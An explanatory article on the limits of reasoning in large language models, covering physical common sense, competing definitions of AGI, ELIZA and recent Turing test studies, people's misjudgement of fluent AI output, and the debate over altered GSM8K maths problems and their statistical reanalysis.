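# The limits of reasoning in large language models, physical common sense and the gap to human-level general intelligence

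## What reasoning, general intelligence and physical common sense mean

A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Systems such as ChatGPT can write essays and computer programs, answer questions on most subjects and do well in professional examinations. Researchers disagree about how much reasoning these results involve, and about how far the systems are from human intelligence, especially in understanding the physical world.

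In June 2023 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the Viva Tech conference in Paris that an AI system could pass the US bar exam but could not load a dishwasher, which a ten-year-old could "learn in 10 minutes". He concluded that "we are missing something really big". Business Insider's *Chatbots like ChatGPT aren't as smart as dogs or cats yet* (2023) reports both remarks. According to Gairola (2026), in *Yann LeCun Says LLMs Are 'Incredibly' Useful*, he made a similar contrast in February 2026, saying that AI did well at mathematics olympiads but could not teach itself to drive in 20 hours of practice, as a 17-year-old can.

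LeCun's remark contains more than one claim to test. Business Insider reports him saying that AI is unable to load a dishwasher, while TheWrap reports him saying that it cannot learn to. A robot that loaded dishwashers well after a year of training on thousands of demonstrations would refute the first version but not the second. LeCun also said that the cause is that the systems learn from text alone, while most human knowledge has nothing to do with language. He could be right about the dishwasher but wrong about the cause if, for example, the main obstacle turned out to be clumsy robot hands. His description of the systems is also out of date, since most large models now take images as well as text.

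### How a language model produces text

Software first cuts the text into tokens, units about as long as a short word or part of one. The network takes all the tokens so far and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. After "The glass fell off the table and", the token "broke" gets a high probability and "sang" gets a very low one. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Writing a page takes hundreds of these steps. The model calculates P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the probability of token number t given everything before it, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of these terms. LeCun observed in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika, that the method suits language because the number of possible words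 is finite and the network can give each one a probability.

The probabilities depend on the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage of training, the network repeatedly predicts the next token of existing text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. In the second stage, experts write sample answers and people rate the model's own answers. Further adjustments then make the preferred kind of answer more likely, which turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions.

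Some tasks need no human rater because a computer can check the result, for example by running a program or verifying a mathematical proof. Reasoning models, such as the early examples OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, are trained using these automatic checks. The model writes many attempts at a problem, each with its intermediate steps (the chain of thought). Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, then makes the kinds of steps that led to correct results more probable.

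The model still writes one token at a time, but it has different text to work from. If a user asks for only the product of 17 and 24, the model has to produce the first digit without any written working. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and that 17 × 4 is 68, it only has to add those two numbers. In *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, a survey of more than 300 papers, Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) similarly say that the written steps help by splitting a problem into smaller ones and holding the intermediate results. Some systems also write many candidate chains of steps and use a second network to choose among them.

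People usually use a model within a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a task. For example, when the model writes a request for a calculation in an agreed format, the harness detects the request, runs a calculator and inserts the result into the text, and the model continues from there. A harness can also supply web searches, a file of notes or a way to send commands to a robot. A test score therefore measures the model and the harness together. Anand and colleagues caution that a higher score may come from the prompt, the search tool or the checking program, without any improvement in general reasoning.

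### Three meanings of "cannot reason"

"Reasoning" has several reasonable definitions, and evidence that bears on one may not bear on another. LeCun's claim that language models "cannot reason in any reasonable definition of the term", quoted in OODA Loop's *Meta AI chief says large language models will not reach human intelligence*, covers all of them.

Sometimes the complaint is only that models get answers wrong. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, February 2026) describes a model that counted three letters "a" in the sequence "a a b b a c c d a", which has four. One such mistake proves little, because the choice of tokens is partly random and the same model may succeed on the next attempt. To support a general claim, researchers need to test current models repeatedly on many questions the models have not seen before, and compare their scores with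 those of people on the same questions. The models need to be current because a score applies only to the model tested.

A critic can also accept a model's answer but object to how the model reached it. Song and colleagues report that language models have found the first digit of a product more easily than the last, although the last is far simpler to work out. In 4,738 × 6,291, for example, the last digit depends only on 8 × 1, so anyone using the method taught in school would get it right. The pattern suggests that the models use a collection of shortcuts that work well enough for small numbers but fail as the numbers grow.

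Errors of this kind give some evidence of how a model reaches its answers, which a test that marks only final answers cannot establish. Researchers also study the network's internal workings and experiment on the chain of thought, altering a written step to see whether the final answer changes to match. If it does not, the model probably did not get its answer from the written steps. Anand and colleagues doubt that these steps faithfully reflect the underlying computation; they may be a plausible story that the model produces alongside its answer.

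Federico Nanni, a data scientist at the Alan Turing Institute in London, goes further in Live Science's *'Not how you build a digital mind'* and calls the written steps "not real reasoning in the human sense". This is partly a claim about resemblance to human thought, and no test score could refute it. The claim that a model's way of reaching answers is unreliable is narrower and more useful, because the critic must then say where errors will occur.

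The remaining complaint is that models that solve a problem can fail when it changes. In one of the survey's examples, a model wrote a correct program to remove lowercase letters from text, but failed when researchers renamed the function from "remove_lowercase" to "removeLowercase", which does not change the task. LeCun describes the same experience in his conversation with Manyika, where a system that had seemed remarkably clever suddenly looks stupid because its training did not include that version of the question.

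Researchers can test whether a model is reasoning by giving it matched problems, each in an original and an altered form. A lower score on the altered problems is evidence of weak reasoning only if they are no harder than the originals, which researchers can check by giving both to people. They also have to consider contamination, the presence of the original questions or close copies in the training data. A contaminated model may have memorized the original answers, in which case its higher score overstates its ability to reason. A drop from 95 per cent to 90 shows a minor weakness, but a model that drops from 95 per cent to 30 probably never learned the method for solving the problems.

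### Embodied, informal and formal reasoning

Song and colleagues also sort failures by the kind of reasoning involved. Their main division is between embodied reasoning, which concerns the physical world and action in it, and non-embodied reasoning, which requires no physical interaction. They split non-embodied reasoning into informal reasoning, meaning the intuitive judgements of everyday and social life, and formal reasoning, which follows explicit rules, as in logic, mathematics and code.

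In the survey's example of an informal failure, a transparent bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who can see what is inside, reads the label. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, gave a probability of 95 per cent that she believes the bag is full of chocolate. In an example of a formal failure, GPT-4 correctly named the actor Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, it replied that it did not have the information. For embodied reasoning, models were asked whether an electric bulb with a house inside it is bigger than the house, and they wrongly said no. They had also said no, correctly, when the bulb was in the house, and they seem to have relied on the usual sizes of bulbs and houses in both cases.

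These examples illustrate the categories, but they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026 because they come from much older systems. Song and colleagues acknowledge that most published evaluations test models that answer directly, and they call for tests of whether newer reasoning methods fix the known failures.

The embodied category is also wide, covering written questions, questions about pictures, and action by robots. The question about the bulb requires no body. Physical common sense, which is everyday knowledge of how objects, bodies and materials behave, is different from embodied competence, which is the ability to perceive and act in the world through a body. LeCun gave an example of physical common sense in the same Paris talk, which Newsio's *Artificial intelligence is not yet as smart as a dog* (2023) reports at greater length: a five-month-old baby takes little notice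 of an object that floats in the air, whereas a nine-month-old is surprised.

Physical common sense and motor skill can exist separately. A person who cannot move their arms may know exactly how to load a dishwasher and direct someone else to do it, and a factory arm can place identical plates in identical racks all day with no knowledge of plates. So when a robot breaks a glass, the fault may lie in what it predicted about the glass, in what its cameras picked up, or in its grip, and the dishwasher remark does not distinguish between these causes.

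### What would count as general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most mental work roughly as well as people. One of the main differences between definitions is whether they include physical skill.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records, leaves physical tasks out of its definition of AGI. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each job, and running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

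OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition doesn't exclude physical work such as plumbing or cleaning, but the word "most" might let a system qualify without being able to do it. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test that does require physical work, in which a machine must enter a kitchen it has never seen and make a cup of coffee.

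LeCun rejects the term AGI altogether. He told Manyika that human intelligence is "not general at all", because evolution fitted it to what the species needed, and that a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess. He and his co-authors develop this argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no single learning method is best for every problem, and conclude that no machine can be good at everything. They argue that a machine could meet a definition limited to what humans can do, but that "general" would then be the wrong word. They propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do and can also fill gaps in human ability.

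Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. On their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The disagreement is mostly about what "general" means, and both sides can be right, since Hassabis and Musk are describing a brain without limits while Goldfeder and colleagues are describing the brains people have. LeCun told Manyika that he has no doubt machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains.

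The paper more usefully distinguishes definitions based on what a system can do from those based on what it can learn to do. The authors prefer the second kind, partly because learning can be measured by how quickly a system picks up a new task. They criticize OpenAI's wording because it requires an ever-growing list of tests. Their own proposal only partly avoids this problem, because someone still has to decide which tasks are important and test the system on them.

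The same machine can thus be close to AGI or far from it:

| Definition | Does physical work count? | What the system must show | If it cannot load a dishwasher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | No | Performance above most professionals, at limited cost | It can still qualify |
| OpenAI's charter | Yes, where it has economic value | Better performance than humans at most such work | It can qualify on the strength of other work |
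| Wozniak's coffee test | Yes | Performance in an unfamiliar kitchen | It would probably fail |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Yes, where it is important | The ability to learn and then exceed people | It falls short if the job is important and it cannot learn it |

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, criticises the forecasting site Metaculus's definition of AGI as both too strict and too lax. The definition requires robotic skill, and robotics lags, so a system able to do remote office jobs might still not meet it. But it doesn't require the ability to carry out long projects or produce new scientific insight, so a system could meet it and be unable to do most of those jobs.

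The gap to human-level general intelligence is not small even when physical tasks are left out. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026 asked about an AGI that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every occupation it enters but does not have to do physical tasks. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050, or 2047 among forecasters with strong records.

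## Why fluent text leads people to overrate a machine

People often see a small sample of what someone can do, often the way they talk, and assume the person has the abilities that usually come with it. For example, no one expects a bar exam to test whether candidates can load a dishwasher, because almost any adult who can pass the exam can also load one. Judging a machine this way can mislead people, and it did so decades before anyone built a large language model.

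### ELIZA's pattern rules

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that exchanged typed messages with a user in the manner of a psychotherapist. His paper *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) includes a sample conversation in which the user types that she is there because her boyfriend made her come, and that he thinks she is depressed. The program says it is sorry to hear that and later asks about her family.

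The program worked from a script that listed keywords, each with its own templates and replies. It scanned the user's sentence for keywords and usually used the highest-ranked one if it found several. In "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" could be keywords. Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher because people who use the word usually have someone particular in mind. The program could then reply "Who in particular are you thinking of".

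Next the program tried to fit the sentence to a template. One template was (0 YOU 0 ME), where each 0 stands for any number of words. It divided "It seems that you hate me" into four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The matching reply rule was (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), where 3 stands for the third part, so the program replied "What makes you think I hate you". The meaning of the third part had no effect on this process, so a user who typed "It seems that you marmalade me" would get the question "What makes you think I marmalade you".

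When a sentence contained no keyword, ELIZA printed a stock remark such as "Please go on" or returned to something it had stored from an earlier sentence containing the word "my". Near the end of the sample conversation, the user types "Bullies", and the program asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come there. A human therapist who asked this would have remembered the boyfriend and seen a possible connection, but ELIZA produced the question because it had found no keyword in "Bullies" and reused a stored sentence.

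The largest keyword dictionary tried with ELIZA at the time held about 50 words, yet Weizenbaum wrote that some subjects "have been very hard to convince" that the program was not human. He gave no count, so the evidence is anecdotal, but his explanation has lasted well. If a patient describes a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum chose the role of therapist because the program could then have almost no knowledge of the world without seeming ignorant. The users supplied the knowledge and insight themselves.

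He also proposed testing whether the listener can "draw valid conclusions" from what it hears, which is a better test than whether it can keep a conversation going. If a man says he is not married and later mentions his wife, a listener who understands him will guess he is widowed or divorced, or perhaps confused. ELIZA discarded nearly everything the user typed, so it could not have made the connection.

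### What judges found in the Turing test

The British mathematician Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that conversation could test machine intelligence. He started from a party game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman, and the man pretends to be the woman. As *Who are you?* (2026) explains, Turing asked whether an interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. People often quote a different standard, under which a machine passes if judges identify it correctly no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes. Turing gave those figures as a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not as the criterion.

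Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego released results for large language models in 2025, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in May 2026. Its design, described in Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة تختبر قدرة الذكاء الاصطناعي على تقليد البشر في المحادثة*, is close to Turing's. Each judge chatted by text with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. Nearly 500 people took part, some of them students at the university and the rest paid volunteers from the research platform Prolific. In a separate replication, some conversations lasted 15 minutes.

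The researchers instructed the models to adopt a particular human personality. Their earlier experiment, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), used this kind of instruction, telling the model to play a young person who wrote very briefly, used slang, made occasional spelling mistakes and did not take the game very seriously. With a persona, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 persuaded judges it was the human in 73 per cent of games. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B did so in 56 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 50 per cent expected from guessing. ELIZA, included for comparison, reached 23 per cent, and OpenAI's older GPT-4o reached 21. *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that GPT-5 has since passed a version of the test too.

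The judges' reasons had little to do with intelligence. One judge chose GPT-4.5 over the real person with 87 per cent confidence and wrote that it had "human vibes". In the 2024 experiment, a judge correctly rejected ELIZA because its answers were odd and it had made no effort to seem human. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones attributes the models' success to the "tone, directness, humor and fallibility" they can show with the right prompt.

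GPT-4.5 passed by Turing's own standard, which matters to anyone who relies on conversation to tell whether a stranger online is a person, but the result is poor evidence about reasoning. Without the persona prompt, GPT-4.5's score fell from 73 per cent to 36 and LLaMa's from 56 to 38. The prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score by telling it how to behave, without improving its ability to solve problems. Judges also took GPT-4o and ELIZA for human about equally often, although only GPT-4o can write programs. A machine can even fail by being too capable, since multiplying two six-digit numbers in a second would reveal that it wasn't human.

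If judges had seen no difference between GPT-4.5 and a person, they would have picked the model as the human about half the time. They picked it 73 per cent of the time, so they did notice a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Whatever traits they took as signs of a human, the prompted model showed them more reliably than the humans did.

In Turing's defense, his test lets the judge ask anything, including the altered problems that researchers use to test reasoning, so the outcome depends heavily on the judges. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) mentions a Turing test among rock climbers in which the model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about the physical side of climbing. In the paper's own experiment, Finnish judges were expected to do better than Americans because models are trained on much less Finnish than English, but the model passed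 in Finland too. According to the paper, other versions of the test have given different results.

Results also depend on how the test is set up. *Who are you?* describes a version in which more than 1.5 million players chatted with a single partner for two minutes and then said whether it was a person or a model. They were right in 68 per cent of games, and in 60 per cent when the partner was a bot. They appear to have done much better than the San Diego judges, but the results are not directly comparable, because the bots were different and a player with only one partner cannot compare it with a real person. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges. These covered conversation and tasks such as captioning images and estimating colours, so they still measured only imitation,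 but across a wider range of tasks.

### Why language is a misleading sign

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) argues that people overrate fluent machines because of a habit from ordinary conversation. To say "You're 15, you can't go to a bar", a speaker has to know a rule about bars and apply it to the listener, so anyone who hears the sentence can reasonably credit the speaker with both the knowledge and the inference. According to the paper, this habit becomes a fallacy when people apply it to machines and assume that whatever is good at language must also be good at thinking.

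The rule for updating odds shows why the same evidence should count differently. Suppose a reader sees a clear page about heart disease and wonders whether the writer understands the subject. The odds that the writer does should change as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(clear page | understands) ÷ P(clear page | does not understand)

If, to use invented figures, 90 per cent of people who understand heart disease could write a clear page about it, and only 10 per cent of people who do not, the ratio is 9. A reader who began with even odds that the writer understood the subject should move to 9 to 1 after reading such a page. A language model writes clear pages on nearly every subject, including those on which it makes mistakes. It is therefore about as likely to write a clear page without understanding the subject as with it, so the ratio is close to 1 and the page's clarity should hardly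 change the reader's mind. The content may still be good evidence, but the reader has to be able to check it.

Mahowald and colleagues distinguish two kinds of linguistic competence. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules and regularities. English speakers use it to recognize that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not, and that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are", although the nearest noun is singular. It also covers exceptions such as "a beautiful five days in New York", where "a" goes with a plural. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to get things done in the world. It depends on abilities that are not specific to language, including formal reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people.

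The distinction rests on evidence from the human brain. Brain scans show a network of areas, usually on the left side, that responds when people listen to, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument or read computer code. People with global aphasia caused by a stroke lose almost all ability to produce or understand language and may keep only a handful of words. Some of them can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems, reason about cause and effect and handle complicated social situations.

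Aphasia shows that thought can survive without language, but it does not show that language can exist without much thought, which is the worry about language models. ELIZA is better evidence for that, although it could not have written an essay. The history of the models is stronger evidence, because their output became grammatical well before it made sense. Mahowald and colleagues compare how several generations of models complete the sentence "The meaning of life is". A network from 2011 produced ungrammatical nonsense. GPT-2, from 2019, wrote grammatical English that made little sense, including the claim that "people are just machines". GPT-3 and GPT-4 produced answers that a person might have given.

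The brain's separation of the two abilities does not show that a neural network separates them in the same way. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) treats this as an open question to investigate inside the models, and suggests that they may need new designs or training methods if the two abilities turn out to be mixed. The distinction is useful whatever the answer, and *Large Language Models* (2023) points out that it is helpful whether or not one accepts the neuroscience behind it.

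Mahowald and colleagues judged that models had nearly reached human level in formal competence in English, but that their functional competence was patchy. They last revised the paper in April 2024, before the first reasoning models, so "patchy" describes older systems. The near-perfect grammar still matters, because once every model writes well, good writing cannot help anyone tell a strong model from a weak one.

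### Two measurements of misplaced trust

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can judge a model's answers from its explanations. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from an academic test, and a version of GPT-4o answered short trivia questions. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to its own answer and had the model explain that answer. The 301 participants saw the question and the explanation, but not the probability, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right.

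On the multiple-choice questions, participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-3.5 got only 55 per cent of its set right. Participants who expected ordinary chatbot performance would have looked overconfident in the models for that reason alone.

Another result does not have this weakness. It measures how often a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The models' internal probabilities ranked the pair correctly about 75 to 78 per cent of the time, while the participants did so only 59 or 60 per cent of the time. The models' probabilities therefore held useful information about which answers to doubt, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

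The researchers then varied the explanations, which began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" and came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the typical long explanation had 115 words and the short one 34, while the shortest kind had about 9 and gave no reasons. People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than those without reasons. But longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They put a right and a wrong answer in the correct order 54 per cent of the time with long explanations and 57 per cent with no reasons, a difference small enough to be chance.

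Wording had a more useful effect, since participants' confidence fell when the model wrote that it was unsure. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which a model's wording matched its internal probability, to simulate a system that always matched the two, and participants' confidence followed the models' accuracy more closely. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because most of them knew too little about the subjects to find a better answer when they doubted the model's.

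Most people decide whether to use a chatbot by trying it on a few questions and forming an impression of what else it can do, rather than by studying one explanation. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people form this impression. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks ranging from college chemistry to logic puzzles.

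Their argument is that a model's usefulness depends on which questions people give it. They write the performance of a model f as

Σₓ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

where h(x | f) is the share of the work that consists of question x, and t is 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 if it does not. An ordinary benchmark fixes the questions in advance. In real use, people choose them according to what they believe about the model, so a better model can do worse. Suppose one model can do arithmetic and nothing else, and its user realises this and gives it only arithmetic. It gets everything right. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, strangely, not the simpler single-variable kind. Its user sees some good answers, assumes that it can do all mathematics and gives it equal amounts of the three. It gets a third of them wrong, although it can do everything the first model can and more.

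To see whether this happens, Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model on the survey responses to predict people's beliefs, then compared its predictions with the actual answers of eight larger models. When right and wrong answers mattered equally, people's expectations fitted GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. When the researchers weighted errors to represent a cautious user, who would rely on a model only if at least 99 per cent sure of its answer, GPT-4 came last with 0.379 and Alpaca, a far weaker model, came first with 0.392. This is plausibly because people see more good answers from a stronger model, which raises their expectations on the questions it gets wrong.

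The difference between 0.379 and 0.392 is small, and the beliefs are predictions of what people would think, so the result is better evidence that greater ability does not remove the problem than that it makes the problem worse. The individual failures are easier to interpret. Llama-2 70B worked out an economic quantity correctly and then failed basic arithmetic. It kept track of players who swapped positions in one football match but lost track in an almost identical problem. In each case, people who had seen the correct answer became more confident about the question that the model then got wrong.

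Vafa and colleagues also checked whether people make the same mistakes about one another. In a smaller survey on chemistry and logic, participants did not know whether each answer came from a human or a language model. Their predictions were more accurate for the humans. Only 15 people supplied the human answers, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but its direction is what one would expect if people judge unknown answerers by a rule they learned from other people.

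Both studies used models that are now old, and Vafa and colleagues expect people's judgements to change as they gain experience. More recent work suggests the problem persists. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research from the same year in which unreliable AI advice made people three times less accurate and twice as confident.

### Underrating a machine after a foolish mistake

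The habit that makes people overrate a fluent machine can also make them underrate one that makes mistakes. If being good at language implied being good at thought, being bad at thought would imply being bad at language, since the two statements are logically equivalent. Mahowald and colleagues call this second inference a fallacy too. Some critics make it when they point to a model's lapses of common sense and conclude that it cannot be a good model of human language, even though its grammar is excellent.

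People usually infer how well someone will do a hard task from how they do an easy one. Someone who cannot add two small numbers will not be able to do calculus, because people learn addition first and calculus depends on it. Vafa and colleagues found that people apply this reasoning to language models. Seeing a model answer a basic question about colour correctly did little to change their expectations on a difficult chemistry question, but seeing it answer incorrectly was more likely to change them. One participant explained, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question". Over a large sample of question pairs, the researchers estimated that a wrong answer had a 46 per cent chance of changing someone's belief about another question, against 32 per cent for a right one.

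Other researchers have found the same sensitivity to easy mistakes. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) reports that Papenmeier and colleagues found people thought a predictive model less accurate when it made errors on tasks labelled "easy" than when it made them on tasks labelled "difficult" or "impossible". Raux and Dreyfuss found something similar. The paper suggests that errors on easy tasks do more damage because they surprise people and leave them unsure what else might go wrong.

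People are right to be surprised, but often wrong to conclude that the system must be weak everywhere. A language model does not learn subjects in the order a child does, and what is easy for a person may not be easy for it. For instance, it takes in tokens rather than single letters, so a model that handles contract law well may struggle with a question about spelling. Similarly, someone who first saw Llama-2's correct economics answer would have trusted it too much on arithmetic, while someone who first saw its arithmetic mistake would probably have wrongly dismissed it on economics.

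Knowing how a program works can also lead people to underrate it. Weizenbaum observed that once someone explains a program plainly enough, its "magic crumbles away" and people stop calling it intelligent. He wanted this to happen to ELIZA, and rightly, because anyone who has read its rules can predict its replies and see its limits. Saying that a large language model only predicts the next token doesn't reveal its limits in the same way. A network needs some way of getting the chemistry right to reliably predict the next token of a worked chemistry problem. Mahowald and colleagues accept that models pick up much non-linguistic ability this way, because people put so much of their knowledge and reasoning into words. LeCun, however, doubts that words can convey enough about the physical world.

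People can distrust a machine even when its overall record is better than a person's. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* cites experiments from 2015 in which people became averse to a forecasting algorithm after watching it work, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. Those algorithms only produced forecasts. A chatbot that makes the same number of errors may lose less trust because it can surround each error with a long, confident explanation.

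## Mathematics, from altered school problems to research proofs

A school mathematics problem has one right answer that non-specialists can check, and a researcher who changes the numbers knows what the new answer should be. One of the best-known arguments that language models cannot reason rests on problems altered in this way. Its evidence dates from 2024, and the strongest models have since progressed from school arithmetic to research mathematics.

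### What happened when researchers altered the problems

GSM8K is a public collection of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. By 2024 the best models got about 95 per cent of its test questions right. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) asked whether the models had learned to solve such problems in general or only these particular ones.

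The researchers, nearly all of them at Apple, turned 100 of the questions into templates, in which variables replace the names and numbers. One question asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. A template for it could use p and q for the two prices, n for the number of minutes at the first price and m for the length of the call. The answer is then

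n × p + (m − n) × q

which here is 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50, or $31. Software can choose new values, subject to conditions that keep the problem sensible (m has to be larger than n, for example), and calculate the new answer. The researchers made 50 versions of each question, 5,000 in all, and gave them to 25 models. Each prompt began with eight worked examples and asked the model to think step by step.

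They also lengthened some problems with clauses that change the calculation. In one version of the phone question, the price falls again to $0.30 after 25 minutes and there is a 25 per cent discount on any bill above $10, so the same call costs $18.

Another set, GSM-NoOp, adds a statement that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both got 88 for Sunday, but then subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

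The table gives the percentage of questions that two weaker and two stronger models answered correctly:

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (Microsoft) | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it (Google) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

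New names and numbers made little difference to the stronger models. Compared with their scores on those altered questions, Phi-3-mini scored 63 points lower with the irrelevant clause, and o1-preview scored 15 points lower. o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did well on longer calculations but still used numbers it should have ignored. In one question, Liam buys school supplies at today's prices, with the irrelevant detail that prices were 10 per cent lower last year. The correct bill is $291, but o1-preview took off 10 per cent and answered $261.90.

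Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models imitated steps from their training data and were not capable of genuine logical reasoning. They noticed, for instance, that models often treated "discount" as multiplication whatever the context.

### Contamination, chance and ambiguous questions

Mirzadeh and colleagues took the small drop from new names and numbers as a hint of contamination, though it could have other causes. GSM8K's questions and answers have been public since 2021, so copies can easily end up in training data. If a problem appears there often enough, a model can give its answer as the most probable continuation of the question, without calculating, but that answer is wrong once the numbers change. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the range of scores on the altered ones, as contamination would produce.

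Luck could also produce this result. For a model with true accuracy p, the score on n independent questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). If the model is right 90 per cent of the time, 100 questions give a standard error of 3 points, so its score could easily fall between 84 and 96. The agreement among 21 models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to be slightly easier than the altered versions, every model would tend to do better on them.

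Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple had treated each model's score on the original problems as exact. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts, Desi Ivanova and two co-authors objected that the comparison involves two samples, so the test should allow for error in both. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that extensive statistical testing would add little to its main point, but they accepted that their results were not significant under Ivanova's assumptions.

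Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran the altered questions again on 20 of the open models. Their statistical model gives each question its own difficulty, since a question that is hard for a language model in one version is likely to be hard in all of them. Only eight of the 20 models showed a significant change. For five of those eight, the effect was no longer significant in any of the four other prompt formats tested, including one that asked for a short program.

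They also found that the altered questions contain larger numbers than the originals, although the Apple team had tried to keep them close. They adjusted for this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question, which gives a rough count of its digits. The adjustment explained the statistical significance in half of the remaining cases. A model that makes mistakes on longer multiplications is weak at arithmetic, but it may still choose the right numbers to multiply.

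A small drop may be real even if it is not statistically significant, and a few small models probably did lose accuracy when the numbers in the problems changed. But GPT-4o's score barely changed, and the evidence never supported a general claim about language models.

The irrelevant clauses had a much larger effect, which chance cannot explain. However, some of the clauses may not be irrelevant. Someone who reads that five kiwis were small may reasonably wonder why the question mentions their size. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tests this explanation. Apple never released its GSM-NoOp questions, so the experimenters had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write new clauses, 945 of which were usable. They then tested GPT-4o, Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on questions containing these clauses. Accuracy fell by about as much as it had in 2024.

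They then had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sort the clauses, and it classed only 117 as truly irrelevant. One of these offered a discount on purchases of 50 or more anchors to a customer who was buying fewer. A typical rejected clause added that the goods had been "on sale for €12 each" the month before, which left two possible prices. On the 117 questions with truly irrelevant clauses, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which was indistinguishable from no loss.

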